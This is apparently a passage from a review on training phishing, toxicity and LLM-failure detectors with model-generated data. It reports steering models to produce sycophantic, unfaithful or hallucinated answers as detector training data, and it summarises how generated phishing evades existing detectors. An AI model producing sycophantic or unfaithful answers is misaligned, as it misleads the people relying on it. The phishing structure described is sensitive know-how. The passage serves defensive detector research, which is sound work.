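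Deshpande and colleagues then took real training sets, replaced the bad answers with steered ones from the smaller model, kept the real acceptable answers and trained a Mistral 7B detector on each mixture. They tested every detector on real examples and compared it with one trained on bad answers that the smaller model wrote in response to a prompt. The scores are AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad answer above a random acceptable one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

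| Concept | Real bad answers | Prompted | Best steered | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

In these 112 runs, the researchers added the vector at every layer of the model. In another 24 runs, all on unfaithfulness, they added the vector at a single layer, and 12 of those runs beat prompting. Steered data beat prompting on three of the four concepts, but in only 41 of the 136 total configurations.

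Saying that steering beat prompting in three of four cases overstates the result. The difference for hallucination is too small to matter, and comparing the best of 28 steered runs with a single prompted run favours steering. The gains for sycophancy and unfaithfulness look real, but even there the best steered data did clearly worse than real data.

To find the few good configurations without training a detector for each, Deshpande and colleagues recommend scoring a sample of the text for success at showing the concept (s), coherence (c) and diversity (d). After rescaling each score to run from 0 to 1, they take the harmonic mean:

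3 / (1/s + 1/c + 1/d)

A harmonic mean is low if any one of the scores in it is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25, whereas three scores of 0.6 give 0.6 on both measures. The rule therefore rejects steering that produces perfect examples of the concept in nearly identical words.

Selecting configurations by the harmonic mean worked better than selecting the one with the highest success score, which tended to produce worse detectors. Still, in the 112 main runs, the correlation between the harmonic mean and the detector's performance never exceeded 0.49 for any concept. For unfaithfulness, coherence alone was a better predictor. The rule helps discard bad configurations with little effort, but a team would still have to test the detectors it trains. Its diversity scores measure variation in wording, so a dataset could score well while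 lacking whole types of attack.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is for the team to choose the type of each email instead of leaving the choice to the generator. If the team's taxonomy includes all ten types and it requests 2,000 emails of each, the expected number of examples of the ninth type rises from 2 to 2,000. The team can do the same with other attributes, such as the sender's role or the pretext. Simula works this way. The generator may still refuse some requests, or label an email as one type but write the kind it writes most often, so the team has to count the emails that belong to each type rather than the number it requested.

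A cheaper option is to prompt for a spread of answers. In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several answers with an estimated probability for each, and a program then draws from that list. This helps because a model that can list eight kinds of invoice fraud may still write the most common kind each time someone asks it for one email. The title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) sums up this gap. Liu and colleagues found that requesting all the answers in a single prompt produced a more diverse set than requesting one or two at a time. The stated probabilities are only the model's guesses, so the team should not treat them as estimates of how often real attackers use each method.

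Rewording a request raises diversity scores more than it increases the variety of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. One embedding-based measure of diversity more than tripled, and among the answers they could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could have been due to chance.

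*GRAID* (Kazemi Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the bank Capital One that tries to control where new examples fall among the embeddings. The first stage adds up the embeddings of the words in an existing example to give one vector. A specially trained Llama model then rebuilds the text from that vector and the name of the example's category. The vector doesn't contain enough information for an exact copy, so the result is a near variant. In the second stage, another model rewrites the examples. An embedding model rejects rewrites that are too close to the original, and a judge model checks that each one still belongs to the right category. Rewrites that fail go back to the rewriting model with an explanation.

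Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested GRAID on two public collections of harmful prompts, starting with 600 real examples per category. Across two classifiers and both collections, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.57 to 0.68 with the original data, 0.67 to 0.73 after the first stage and 0.68 to 0.77 after the second. Each stage also enlarged the training set, so some of the gain may come from having more examples. The comparison between checked and unchecked rewrites held size constant. Checking raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.05, and in one case the classifier did worse with unchecked rewrites than without the second stage. Varied examples seem to help only if a person or an automated check confirms that they are still attacks of the right kind.

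In the multilingual study, switching models added more variety than asking the same model again, with similarities of 0.750 between models and 0.857 within one. This gives using several generators better support than the Hivemind results might suggest, though Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not yield real diversity because their training overlaps. The advantage of switching may also be growing. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026, on three representative measures, outputs from the same model became more alike and outputs from different models became less alike.

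Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested how the source of training data affects the trained model. They collected answers to the same general questions from people, a single Llama model and a mixture of four models, then fine-tuned Llama models on each set. Models trained on the mixture predicted human-written text better than those trained on the single model's answers, which suggests that the mixture was the closer substitute for human data. The human answers still had the most varied vocabulary. Because the single source was always a Llama model too, some of the mixture's advantage may come from avoiding training a model on its own family's output. The experiment did not involve attacks or detectors.

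Much of the difference between models is also superficial. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* finds that models share content but open and close their responses in distinctive ways. Using four generators might therefore give the team the same three frauds with four styles of greeting. The variety in style helps somewhat, since a detector trained on one generator might learn to recognise its greetings, but it does not improve coverage.

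### Adding a type the generator does not know

The tenth type in the worked example could have a probability of zero because the request never leads to it, the generator refuses to write it, or the generator lacks the information to write it. A better taxonomy or prompting for a range of answers may solve the first problem. If the generator lacks the information, most of the remedies fail.

Verbalized sampling draws on what the generator learned in training. GRAID stays within the categories of its starting examples, and steering requires examples of the concept to calculate a vector. A taxonomy written by the generator will probably have the same gap as its emails. A second model can help if its training data included the missing type. If it writes that type 1 percent of the time and supplies half of the 20,000 emails, the team can expect about 100 examples. But for a fraud that first appeared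 last month, that rate may be zero for every available model.

The remaining option is to use information from outside the models. An analyst who has read an incident report can add an entry to the taxonomy, and for many frauds a description will be enough for the generator to write examples. If its training data includes no cases of salary redirection, it can still combine what it learned from text about payroll offices and bank accounts. This is much less likely to work for malware that exploits an unfamiliar flaw, because the missing knowledge is technical and code based on a plausible guess won't run.

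A real example is better than a description, but it matters how the team uses it. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on about 1,000 examples, including a single metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. When they asked for metaphors about time, the model did not use the sandwich, and 48 percent of its answers compared time to a river. It produced an implausible comparison of this kind only after the training data repeated the example five to seven times. One new attack in a large fine-tuning set could likewise have little effect. The imagined team would probably do better to put the email into the generator's prompt as a seed and reserve a fixed share of the set for its variants.

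## Labels, harmless examples and the share of real data

A team that generates attacks usually labels each one according to what it asked the model to write. If it asked for a fraudulent email, it labels the output "phishing" whatever the model wrote, so some labels will be wrong. Even correct labels can mislead a detector if the attacks differ from the harmless examples in some way unrelated to fraud.

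### When a requested attack is not an attack

A refusal is the easiest failure to spot. Inert text is harder to spot because it looks like an attack, even though it could not deceive anyone. In *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025) used a Llama model to turn real articles into fake news by changing selected facts. In one article, the model was supposed to replace a warning about marijuana's effect on young brains with a claim that the drug improves thinking. It added the false claim but left the warning in place, so the article contradicted itself.

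If the model writes a valid phishing email of the wrong type, such as one from a fake supplier instead of a fake lawyer, the team's count of attack types will be wrong, but the error won't harm a detector that only separates phishing from harmless email.

Suppose the team requests 10,000 attacks, and 8 percent of the responses are refusals and 5 percent are harmless emails. Then 1,300 of the 10,000 examples labelled "phishing" are not attacks. The 500 harmless emails probably do more damage than the 800 refusals, because real inboxes contain many ordinary emails, such as invoices, and few chatbot refusals.

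The team now applies a rule that removes 95 percent of the refusals. A judge model then rejects 80 percent of the remaining non-attacks, but also 3 percent of the valid attacks. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Valid attacks | Harmless emails | Refusals | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 8,700 | 500 | 800 | 13% |
| After the rule | 8,700 | 500 | 40 | 5.8% |
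| After the judge | 8,439 | 100 | 8 | 1.3% |

### What each filter lets through

Rules take little compute and are predictable. They can detect stock refusal phrases, set a minimum length and remove near-copies. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, generated patent texts to train classifiers, and discarded abstracts of fewer than 50 words and texts that overlapped too heavily with a real patent or with each other. Such rules let through any harmless email of reasonable length. Stricter rules can remove valid attacks. For example, requiring every phishing email to contain a link would discard frauds that only ask the victim to reply.

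A judge model assesses meaning, so it can reject a fluent email that contains no improper request. But it keeps only the attacks it recognises, as did the moderation model that Chu and colleagues used to select harmful responses. In the table above, the judge discards 261 valid attacks. As with refusals, the loss matters most if it is concentrated in one type of attack. If all 261 belonged to a type with 870 examples, that type would lose 30 percent of its examples.

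High marks from a judge don't guarantee useful training data either. Yousefiramandi and Cooney had a model score 16,000 synthetic texts for plausibility, novelty and fit with the requested label. A generator's average score correlated only weakly (0.24) with the performance of classifiers trained on its texts. Fit with the label had the strongest correlation, at 0.58, and technical plausibility the weakest, at 0.13. These figures are rough because the study compared so few generators, but there is good reason to expect a weak relationship, since a judge marks one text at a time and would give full marks to 10,000 versions of the same excellent email. Judging is still worth doing, as the checks in Capital One's GRAID system improved its classifiers slightly.

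Human reviewers can catch flawed examples. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, generated emails for a fictitious energy company and had several team members read each one. After rounds of revision, they still removed 23 of 169 candidates, or 14 percent. Some of the 23 contained contradictory clues. In others, the sender and link looked plausible for the opposite label, readers could take a misspelled address for a deliberate trick, or it was unclear whether the sender worked for the company.

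Nobody will read 20,000 emails that closely, so the imagined team would have to check a sample. If it drew 200 emails at random from the filtered set in the table, it should expect two or three wrong labels, with an 8 percent chance of finding none. Checking the sample would give the team a rough error rate but leave nearly all the errors in the set.

People also make mistakes when labeling. Winokur and colleagues gave 30 members of the public a short lesson on phishing and asked them to sort the emails. The participants mistook 25 percent of the phishing emails for legitimate ones, and did better when a phishing email contained more familiar warning signs. Specialists would presumably make fewer mistakes, but a human filter, like a judge model, will tend to keep obvious attacks and discard subtle ones.

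### The machine-writing shortcut

The team's 20,000 attacks all come from a language model, while its harmless examples are business emails that people wrote. Even if the filters work perfectly, the detector can separate the two classes by recognising machine writing, perhaps from its even tone or neat paragraphs, without learning anything about fraud. A detector that does this will score very well on any test set built the same way, but on the mail server it will flag an honest email that an employee polished with a chatbot and miss a fraudulent one that a criminal typed by hand.

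The remedy is to think of the training set as four cells and see which ones are empty:

| | Harmless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-written** | The company's ordinary email | The 50 real frauds |
| **Model-written** | Generated or rewritten business email | The 20,000 generated frauds |

With one cell empty and the other three well filled, the likely error is easy to predict:

| Empty cell | What the detector can learn | Likely error |
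|---|---|---|
| Model-written, harmless | Machine writing means an attack | Flags honest emails written with a chatbot |
| Human-written, malicious | Human writing means safe | Misses attacks that people wrote |
| Model-written, malicious | Machine writing means safe | Misses attacks that models wrote |
| Human-written, harmless | Human writing means an attack | Flags ordinary email |

Cells can also be too unequal without being empty. The shortcut is useless to the detector only if

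P(malicious | model-written) = P(malicious | human-written),

which means that the same fraction of each kind of writing is malicious.

*Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (Lee, 2025) tests live models on a public collection of 726 human-written and 998 model-written legitimate emails, and 504 human-written and 943 model-written phishing emails. Phishing makes up fairly similar shares of the human-written emails (41 percent) and the model-written ones (49 percent), so knowing who wrote an email hardly helps to tell whether it is phishing. The dataset from Toth and colleagues is exactly balanced because it has the same number of variants for every real email. By contrast, the generated part of the training data in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* has 41,333 phishing emails and only 6,242 legitimate ones. A detector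 that labeled all of these emails as phishing would be right 87 percent of the time.

*Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023) measured the errors classifiers make when some kinds of articles are left out of their training data. The study trained classifiers on different mixtures of real and fake celebrity news, written by people or by ChatGPT, and tested them on all four kinds. When the real news in the training data was half human-written and half machine-written but all the fakes were human-written, the classifier reported in detail caught 80 percent of human-written fakes and only 20 percent of machine-written ones. When all the fakes in the training data were machine-written instead, it caught 26 percent of human-written fakes.

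The classifier did worst when machines had written all the real news in its training set and people had written all the fakes, catching 4 percent of machine-written fakes. It caught 98 percent when a third of the training fakes were machine-written.

However, filling all four cells did not give the most even results. With equal numbers of human-written and machine-written fakes, the classifier still did best on machine-written fakes and worst on human-written real news. A classifier trained only on human-written articles did almost as well on machine-written news as on human-written news, and Su and colleagues recommend this approach when nobody knows what mixture the detector will be used on. This is consistent with the equation, because authorship cannot separate the classes when people wrote all the training articles. These detectors still caught machine-written fakes more easily, a bias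 that *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) had already described.

The imagined team cannot follow that recommendation with only 50 human-written attacks. If it added its 50 frauds to 20,000 ordinary emails, just 0.25 percent of the human-written examples would be malicious, so a detector could still do well in training by treating human writing as safe. The team could instead have the generator rewrite the company's harmless emails, with the same settings and format as the attacks, and train mostly on model-written text in both classes. It would then rely less on its real harmless email, which is its most accurate data. Keeping some of that email and giving the 50 frauds extra weight is probably better than either extreme.

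### An artefact in 2,000 synthetic emails

Generating both classes removes the most obvious shortcut, but the instructions for each class can create others. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 language models as email agents on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, all synthetic. In 98.4 percent of the legitimate emails, the domain in the sender's address (the part after the @ sign) matched the domain in the link. The two match much less often in real email, since colleagues share Google Docs and meeting invitations link to Zoom.

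Litvak had written instructions telling the models to compare the two domains, and these appeared to work very well. GPT-4o-mini, following them, caught 93.7 percent of the phishing and blocked only 3.8 percent of the legitimate emails. To check how much of this result was due to the dataset, Litvak looked at the 16 legitimate emails whose domains did not match. The models blocked these 54.0 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent for the other legitimate emails. Because this sample was small, Litvak generated another 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains and tested two models on them. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 percent, and Grok 4.1 blocked 89 percent, although Grok 4.1 had blocked only 1.1 percent of the original legitimate emails.

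The same weakness also lets attacks through. The corpus included 73 phishing emails whose domains matched, and GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1 percent of them.

These models followed a written instruction, but a classifier trained on the corpus could find the pattern without one. If the 73 were the only phishing emails with matching domains, a detector that only compared domains would score well on it, flagging 92.7 percent of the phishing and 1.6 percent of the legitimate email.

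Litvak had checked the quality of the legitimate emails, and at least 6 of the 11 models had accepted 98.7 percent of them under at least one set of instructions. That check could not have revealed the problem, because an email with matching domains is plausible on its own and only the proportion of such emails is wrong. Nearly all the legitimate emails also greeted the recipient by name and mentioned earlier contact. The generation rules banned urgent language from them, so a detector trained on this data could easily learn to flag any legitimate email with a deadline as suspicious.

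The imagined team can look for such patterns by counting simple features, such as links, greetings, deadlines and length, in both classes and in its own inboxes. It could also train a basic classifier on those features alone. If that classifier does nearly as well as the full detector, the detector may not have learned much beyond those features.

### Writing hard negatives in pairs

Random business email contains very few hard negatives, such as a supplier's genuine notice of new bank details, so a detector trained on it may learn to treat any mention of new bank details as fraud. Written rules for permitted content, like those behind Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, are one way to get more hard negatives.

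Generating each attack together with a harmless counterpart keeps the topic and tone the same, so the detector has to rely on other differences. Winokur and colleagues gave ChatGPT 5.2 40 earlier emails with six features marked on each: a link, an attachment, a generic greeting, urgent language, an outside sender and a request for personal information. The model then wrote one pair at a time, such as a legitimate and a fraudulent email about the same payroll adjustment. The researchers reviewed each pair, and often edited it, before requesting the next. They let some legitimate emails contain suspicious features, made some phishing emails subtle, and changed their instructions when too many attacks relied on the same combination of features.

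The 146 remaining emails show how difficult it is to balance features across the classes. Links appeared in 52 percent of the legitimate emails and 67 percent of the phishing emails, but the gaps were wider for urgent language (10 and 62 percent) and outside senders (18 and 74 percent). A simple classifier given only the six features was right 77 percent of the time. These features are more common in real phishing, so removing every difference would be a mistake, but if the differences are too large, the detector can rely on them and ignore the rest of the email.

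Another classifier, which read the text, was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the people in the study. It may have learned real signs of phishing, or patterns in ChatGPT's writing that no reader would notice. Winokur and colleagues warn that such patterns may remain after editing, and they did not test the classifiers on real email.

For the imagined team, a good pair might contain a fraud that tells the accounts department to pay into a new account today, and a genuine notice that asks the department to confirm the change by calling a number already on file. The team should also write some genuine notices that sound urgent and some frauds that sound relaxed. But if a fraud and a genuine notice differ only in who sent them, a detector that reads only the text cannot separate them, and training on both labels teaches it nothing useful. The team would need to give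 the detector information about the sender or accept that it will miss that fraud.

### How much real data to keep

The team can train on synthetic data alone, add synthetic examples to its real ones, or replace some real examples with synthetic ones without changing the total. Adding examples changes both the mixture and the size of the training set, so it can be hard to tell which change produced a gain.

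Yousefiramandi and Cooney separated these effects in experiments on patents. They trained classifiers to assign 64 categories, starting with different numbers of real patents. The scores below are one classifier's F1, pooled over all categories.

| Real patents | Real only | Best result with synthetic text added |
|---|---|---|
| 165 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 781 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 1,409 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 9,566 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

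Synthetic patents raised one classifier's score from 0.12 to 0.70, but most of the gain came from the size of the training set. Repeating the 165 real patents until the set was as large as the synthetic one raised the score to 0.68. A second classifier benefited much more from new text, scoring 0.62 with synthetic patents and 0.35 with repeated ones. With 781 real patents, a program that swapped, inserted and deleted words did almost as well (0.750) as a language model writing new patents (0.756).

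Yousefiramandi and Cooney then fixed the total size of the training set and varied the mix of real and synthetic text. Both classifiers did best when 20 to 30 percent of the set was real. The first scored 0.70 with that mix and 0.29 on synthetic text alone. There were only 165 real patents, so most of the real portion must have been repeats. A small collection can therefore still be valuable if the classifier trains on it often enough.

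*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) reports a similar pattern on eight datasets for fact verification and question answering. Replacing up to 90 percent of the human-written data with synthetic data lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10 percent lowered it sharply. Adding as few as 125 human-written examples to purely synthetic training data improved the models.

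Too much synthetic data can also be worse than none. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) tested thirty ratios of synthetic to real images for training a model that counts branches in pictures of plants. The error was lowest at seven to one, 7.6 percent below the error with real images alone. It changed little up to 18 to one, but beyond about 22 to one the model did worse than with no synthetic images.

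For ordinary fake news, synthetic data began to hurt at a much smaller share. Sittar and colleagues first used a test set that included synthetic fakes. F1 kept rising as the synthetic share of the training set grew, from 0.529 with none to 0.695 with 90 percent. They then tested a stronger classifier on ordinary fake news only. Its F1 rose slightly, from 0.778 to 0.789, with 10 percent synthetic data, then fell to 0.734 with 20 percent and 0.432 with 30 percent.

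The exact figures are not very reliable, because the study had only 338 synthetic articles. The score was also 0.432 at 30, 50 and 90 percent, which suggests that the classifier was giving every article the same label. Sittar and colleagues blame differences between synthetic and real misinformation. The machine-writing shortcut may also have contributed, because all their machine-written articles were fake. A classifier that learned to recognise machine writing would improve on the mixed test and get worse on the real one, as theirs did.

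No single ratio fits all of these results. Even for language model training, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that the best share was about 30 percent for one kind of rephrased web text and different for other kinds. The useful amount of synthetic data seems to depend on how closely it resembles real data and how many real examples the team already has. None of these five studies involved training a cyberattack detector, though researchers have compared real, mixed and synthetic training sets for Android malware.

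With 50 real frauds and 20,000 synthetic ones, the imagined team has 400 synthetic frauds for each real one, far beyond the ratio at which the plant-counting model got worse. If the team repeated each real fraud 100 times, a fifth of the attacks would be real, close to the best mixture for patents, but the detector might then memorise the suppliers' names in those 50 emails. The team also has to choose the ratio for each class separately. If humans wrote only a fifth of the attacks but all of the harmless emails, the detector can go back to recognising machine writing instead of fraud.

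## Phishing and toxic text

A language model can write a complete phishing email or hateful post, because both consist mainly of text. The post is harder to label. An email is phishing if the sender lies about who they are or what they want in order to get money or information, but people who agree on every fact about a post can still disagree about whether it is toxic.

### What a generated phishing email leaves out

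*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of phishing written by language models, divides a phishing message into a false story, a requested action, pressure to comply and a means of acting, such as a link. In the imagined team's fraud, an email might blame an audit for the change of bank details, ask for payment today and give the new account number. A generator can vary each part separately, along with the sender's supposed role, the language, the tone and the amount of detail about the target. If it has no real details about a target, it can invent plausible ones. This helps a defender keep employees' personal information out of a training set, but Chen and colleagues consider it unclear whether invented details work as well as real ones.

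Real emails also have headers, which record the servers that handled them and whether the sender's address passed authentication checks. A language model can write headers, but the servers listed would only be plausible examples of what criminals use. Links have a similar problem, because an invented web address has no registration date or web page. The sender's history with a company exists only in that company's own archive.

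In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), Miao, Chen and colleagues tested how well detectors work without that history. They simulated an office from the archived emails of Enron, a failed energy company, and had some of the simulated employees attack colleagues from compromised accounts. They ran two small, ready-made detectors that read only the text. When the attackers knew nothing of earlier correspondence and wrote to their most frequent contact, the detectors had AUROC scores of 0.80 and 0.85. When the attackers could use ten past emails, the scores fell to 0.60 and 0.66. When a second compromised account sent supporting messages, both detectors did slightly worse than guessing.

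Real attackers may be less skilful than simulated ones, but there is good reason to expect the same weakness in a real office. A phishing message sent from a colleague's own account about a real project may contain nothing suspicious, and it would pass authentication checks because the account is genuine. The best evidence might be that this colleague has never asked for a payment before, which a detector trained on single generated emails cannot detect.

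### A small detector trained on generated phishing

In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues measured how well detectors trained on generated email work on real email. They asked a language model a series of questions about each generated email, including whether it conveyed urgency or panic, how much flattery it contained, how suspicious its link was and how closely it resembled marketing. They combined the answers into a phishing score, which they used to discard weak examples and steer the generator towards particular traits.

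Questions about urgency and suspicious links matched the true labels well, but some others did not. Such a filter favours emails with familiar warning signs. A calm note about new bank details, with no link or deadline, would score low on most of the questions, even though it is the kind of fraud the imagined team wants to catch.

Eskandarian and colleagues also compared the wording of phishing and legitimate emails, giving more weight to distinctive words. In their plot, generated phishing is closer to legitimate email than older, real phishing is, and they conclude that generated phishing is more likely to evade detection. This is plausible, but about 98 percent of their real legitimate emails came from Enron, so any phishing in fluent business English would probably resemble them more closely.

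The generated collection is mostly phishing, but each single-source experiment used only 13,692 emails, and the scores imply that about 46 percent of these were phishing. The paper does not explain how the researchers derived the smaller set from the collection.

They started with an LSTM, a small network that reads an email word by word, and then a BiLSTM, which reads it in both directions. They added attention, which lets the network give some words more weight than others. Finally, they trained the BiLSTM to imitate a larger model, MobileBERT, a technique called distillation. The quantity that training minimises is

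L = αL_hard + (1 − α)τ²L_soft

where L_hard measures errors against the true labels and L_soft measures how far the small model's probabilities are from MobileBERT's. The researchers set α to 0.5, which weights the two equally apart from the factor τ². The temperature τ, which they set to 2, makes the probabilities less extreme, so the small model can learn how doubtful MobileBERT was about each email. The distilled detector has 4.5 million parameters, compared with MobileBERT's 25.3 million, and runs about seven times faster.

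All the results below are for real email. The false-positive rates are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall in the paper.

| Detector | Recall after real training | False-positive rate after real training | Recall after generated training | False-positive rate after generated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84% | 11% | 45% | 5% |
| BiLSTM | 89% | 9% | 51% | 4% |
| BiLSTM with attention | 95% | 6% | 63% | 6% |
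| Distilled BiLSTM | 97% | 2% | 98% | 17% |

The first three detectors, trained on generated email, missed between 37 and 55 percent of real phishing. Eskandarian and colleagues conclude that synthetic data alone cannot capture the full variety of real attacks, though the machine-writing shortcut may also have contributed. The distilled detector caught nearly all the real phishing but flagged about a sixth of the legitimate email. If the imagined team received a million emails a day, it would get roughly 170,000 false alarms.

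Models pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text were much more accurate on real email after training on generated email. Five of them, all much larger than the distilled detector, reached 90 to 94 percent accuracy, while the detectors in the first three rows reached at most 80 percent after the same training. The distilled detector benefited indirectly from pretraining, since it used MobileBERT's word embeddings and learned to imitate its answers. A team with mostly synthetic data would therefore do better to start from a small pretrained model than from an untrained network.

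The test on real email may have been too easy. The generated emails include paraphrases of real ones, and the paper does not describe any step to keep paraphrases of test emails out of the training set. MobileBERT's scores are also identical on every measure whether it was trained on real email and tested on generated email or the reverse, which looks like a copying error.

Trained on both kinds of email, the distilled detector reached 95 percent recall and 98 percent precision. The test set also contained both kinds, so these figures do not measure how well the detector would do on real email alone.

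### Ten existing detectors on model-written phishing

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test than Kulal and colleagues, who used 88 emails. They ran five academic and five industrial detectors, without retraining, on phishing and legitimate email from public datasets. They sorted the ways of producing phishing with a language model into nine "stages", according to what the attacker controls: the request, the role given to the model, the scenario, information about the target, the conversation with the model, the rewriting of its output, the form of the communication, an automated workflow or the model itself. Attackers can combine these stages in any order. The tests covered six of them, leaving out the conversation, the form of communication and changes to the model.

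The main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. It is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one no better than chance and −1 for one that is always wrong. Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on model-written email than on human-written email. SecureNet, the best on human-written email, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The exception, Phishing Email Agent, still scored poorly, rising from 0.22 to 0.27.

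The table gives results for three of the detectors. ScamLLM is an academic system originally designed to screen requests to chatbots. SpamAssassin and Rspamd are two of the industrial detectors.

| Test emails | ScamLLM | SpamAssassin | Rspamd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Model-written, all together | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Direct request | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Model given a role | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.04 |
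| Model given a scenario | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Rewritten mainly by replacing words | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Rewritten freely | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Automated workflow with GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Automated workflow with DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

No generation method is hardest for every detector. For example, free rewriting left ScamLLM almost useless but hardly affected SpamAssassin. Most of the rows come from different datasets, so the differences between them may be due more to the topics or the legitimate emails than to the method.

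Chen and colleagues ran two better-controlled comparisons. In the first, they had the same 1,600 phishing messages rewritten in three ways, and the choice of method significantly changed what the detectors caught. In the second, they changed only the generator and kept the instructions and workflow the same, and the recall of all ten detectors changed. SecureNet caught 7.4 percent of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote, while another academic detector, based on XGBoost, caught 87.8 percent. The two had nearly identical correlation scores on that test, about 0.20, so the XGBoost detector must also have flagged many legitimate emails.

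Among the freely rewritten emails, those that the two best detectors missed were 31 to 39 percentage points less likely than those they caught to contain explicit requests to log in or submit information. General conversational style mattered little in a separate comparison of those two detectors.

Chen and colleagues also scored the emails for six kinds of persuasion, such as appeals to authority and attempts to be liked. In human-written email, phishing scored higher than legitimate email on every pair of persuasive features they examined. In model-written email, most of these differences disappeared or reversed, mainly because language models made legitimate emails more persuasive too. A detector that has learned to treat warm, persuasive language as a sign of phishing would flag many legitimate emails that employees wrote with a chatbot.

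These tests measured existing detectors, so they do not show how much synthetic training data would improve them. They do suggest that the imagined team should divide its 20,000 emails among several generators and several ways of producing the text, and include some frauds that ask for money without the usual alarming phrases. The same models should write persuasive legitimate emails for the harmless class. The low recall in the BiLSTM study is a strong reason to keep the 50 real frauds in the training set alongside the synthetic ones.

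### ToxiGen and later work on hate speech

In collections of real toxic posts, minority groups appear mostly as targets of abuse, a problem that generated text seemed well suited to fix. In one collection, more than 93 percent of the posts that mentioned Jewish people were toxic. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat any mention of the group as toxic, then flag harmless remarks about the group and miss hateful ones that contain no slurs.

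For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. They began with subtly hateful sentences from hate forums and Reddit, and harmless ones from blogs and news articles. They gave GPT-3 small sets of these as examples, read its output and added the best sentences to the examples. The final dataset has 274,186 statements, 98.2 percent of which contain no profanity or slurs.

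For about 14,000 of the statements, the researchers used an existing classifier to steer GPT-3 towards sentences that the classifier would misclassify. This produced hateful statements that the classifier would label harmless, and hard negatives, which are harmless statements that it would label hateful.

Fine-tuning existing classifiers on ToxiGen improved their performance by 7 to 19 percent on three collections of human-written implicit hate. This is good evidence that synthetic text can improve a classifier already trained on real posts, but much weaker evidence that it can replace those posts.

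In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale and tried to imitate the people who write hate speech. They had a model infer descriptions of likely authors from posts on 4chan, an online forum, and added general descriptions of people from another source. They selected 2,285 of the 457,000 descriptions, choosing ones as different from one another as possible. Eight language models then wrote statements about 34 identity groups in the voices of these characters. Several judge models labelled the statements, and the researchers drew a balanced training set of 67,000 from the 791,000 labelled.

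A small pretrained model with 184 million parameters, trained on this set, averaged an F1 of 77.5 percent on four outside benchmarks, three of them human-written. Four existing detectors averaged 71, 74, 75 and 78.5 percent on the same benchmarks in tests by Zhang, Yang and colleagues. Training on generated hate speech therefore produced a detector about as good as the best of the four. Much of the best existing detector's average comes from a score of 90.8 percent on one benchmark, so the new detector may be more consistent.

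*ToxiGAN* (2026) compares synthetic text with real data more directly. A language model supplies neutral reference text to a separate generator, which learns to write toxic text. Across four datasets and two classifiers, this method worked better on average than other ways of adding synthetic examples. In many cases, it also beat an "ideal" baseline that used real labelled text.

### Missing insults, codes and languages

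*So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025) reported less favourable results for models that rewrite toxic text politely. The models trained on synthetic toxic text all did worse than the one trained on human-annotated text. The paper attributes this mainly to the narrower vocabulary of the synthetic data. The human data contained 390 different insults. One Qwen model used the same expletive more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common term in the human data.

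These were rewriting models, so the result is only indirect evidence about detectors. A detector would probably have less trouble with a missing insult, because it can sometimes judge a post from the rest of the sentence. But short posts may contain little besides the insult. Deshpande and colleagues also found that training on real toxic answers produced a better detector than training on prompted or steered ones.

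Adding a list of insults would help with vocabulary but not with coded language. *Guardians and Offenders* cites a definition of implicit toxicity that includes euphemism, sarcasm, metaphor and meanings that depend on knowledge of social norms. Some codes are meant to look like ordinary words to outsiders, including moderators. A generator can use a code only if its training data or instructions contain it, and users can switch to a new code as soon as moderators learn the old one.

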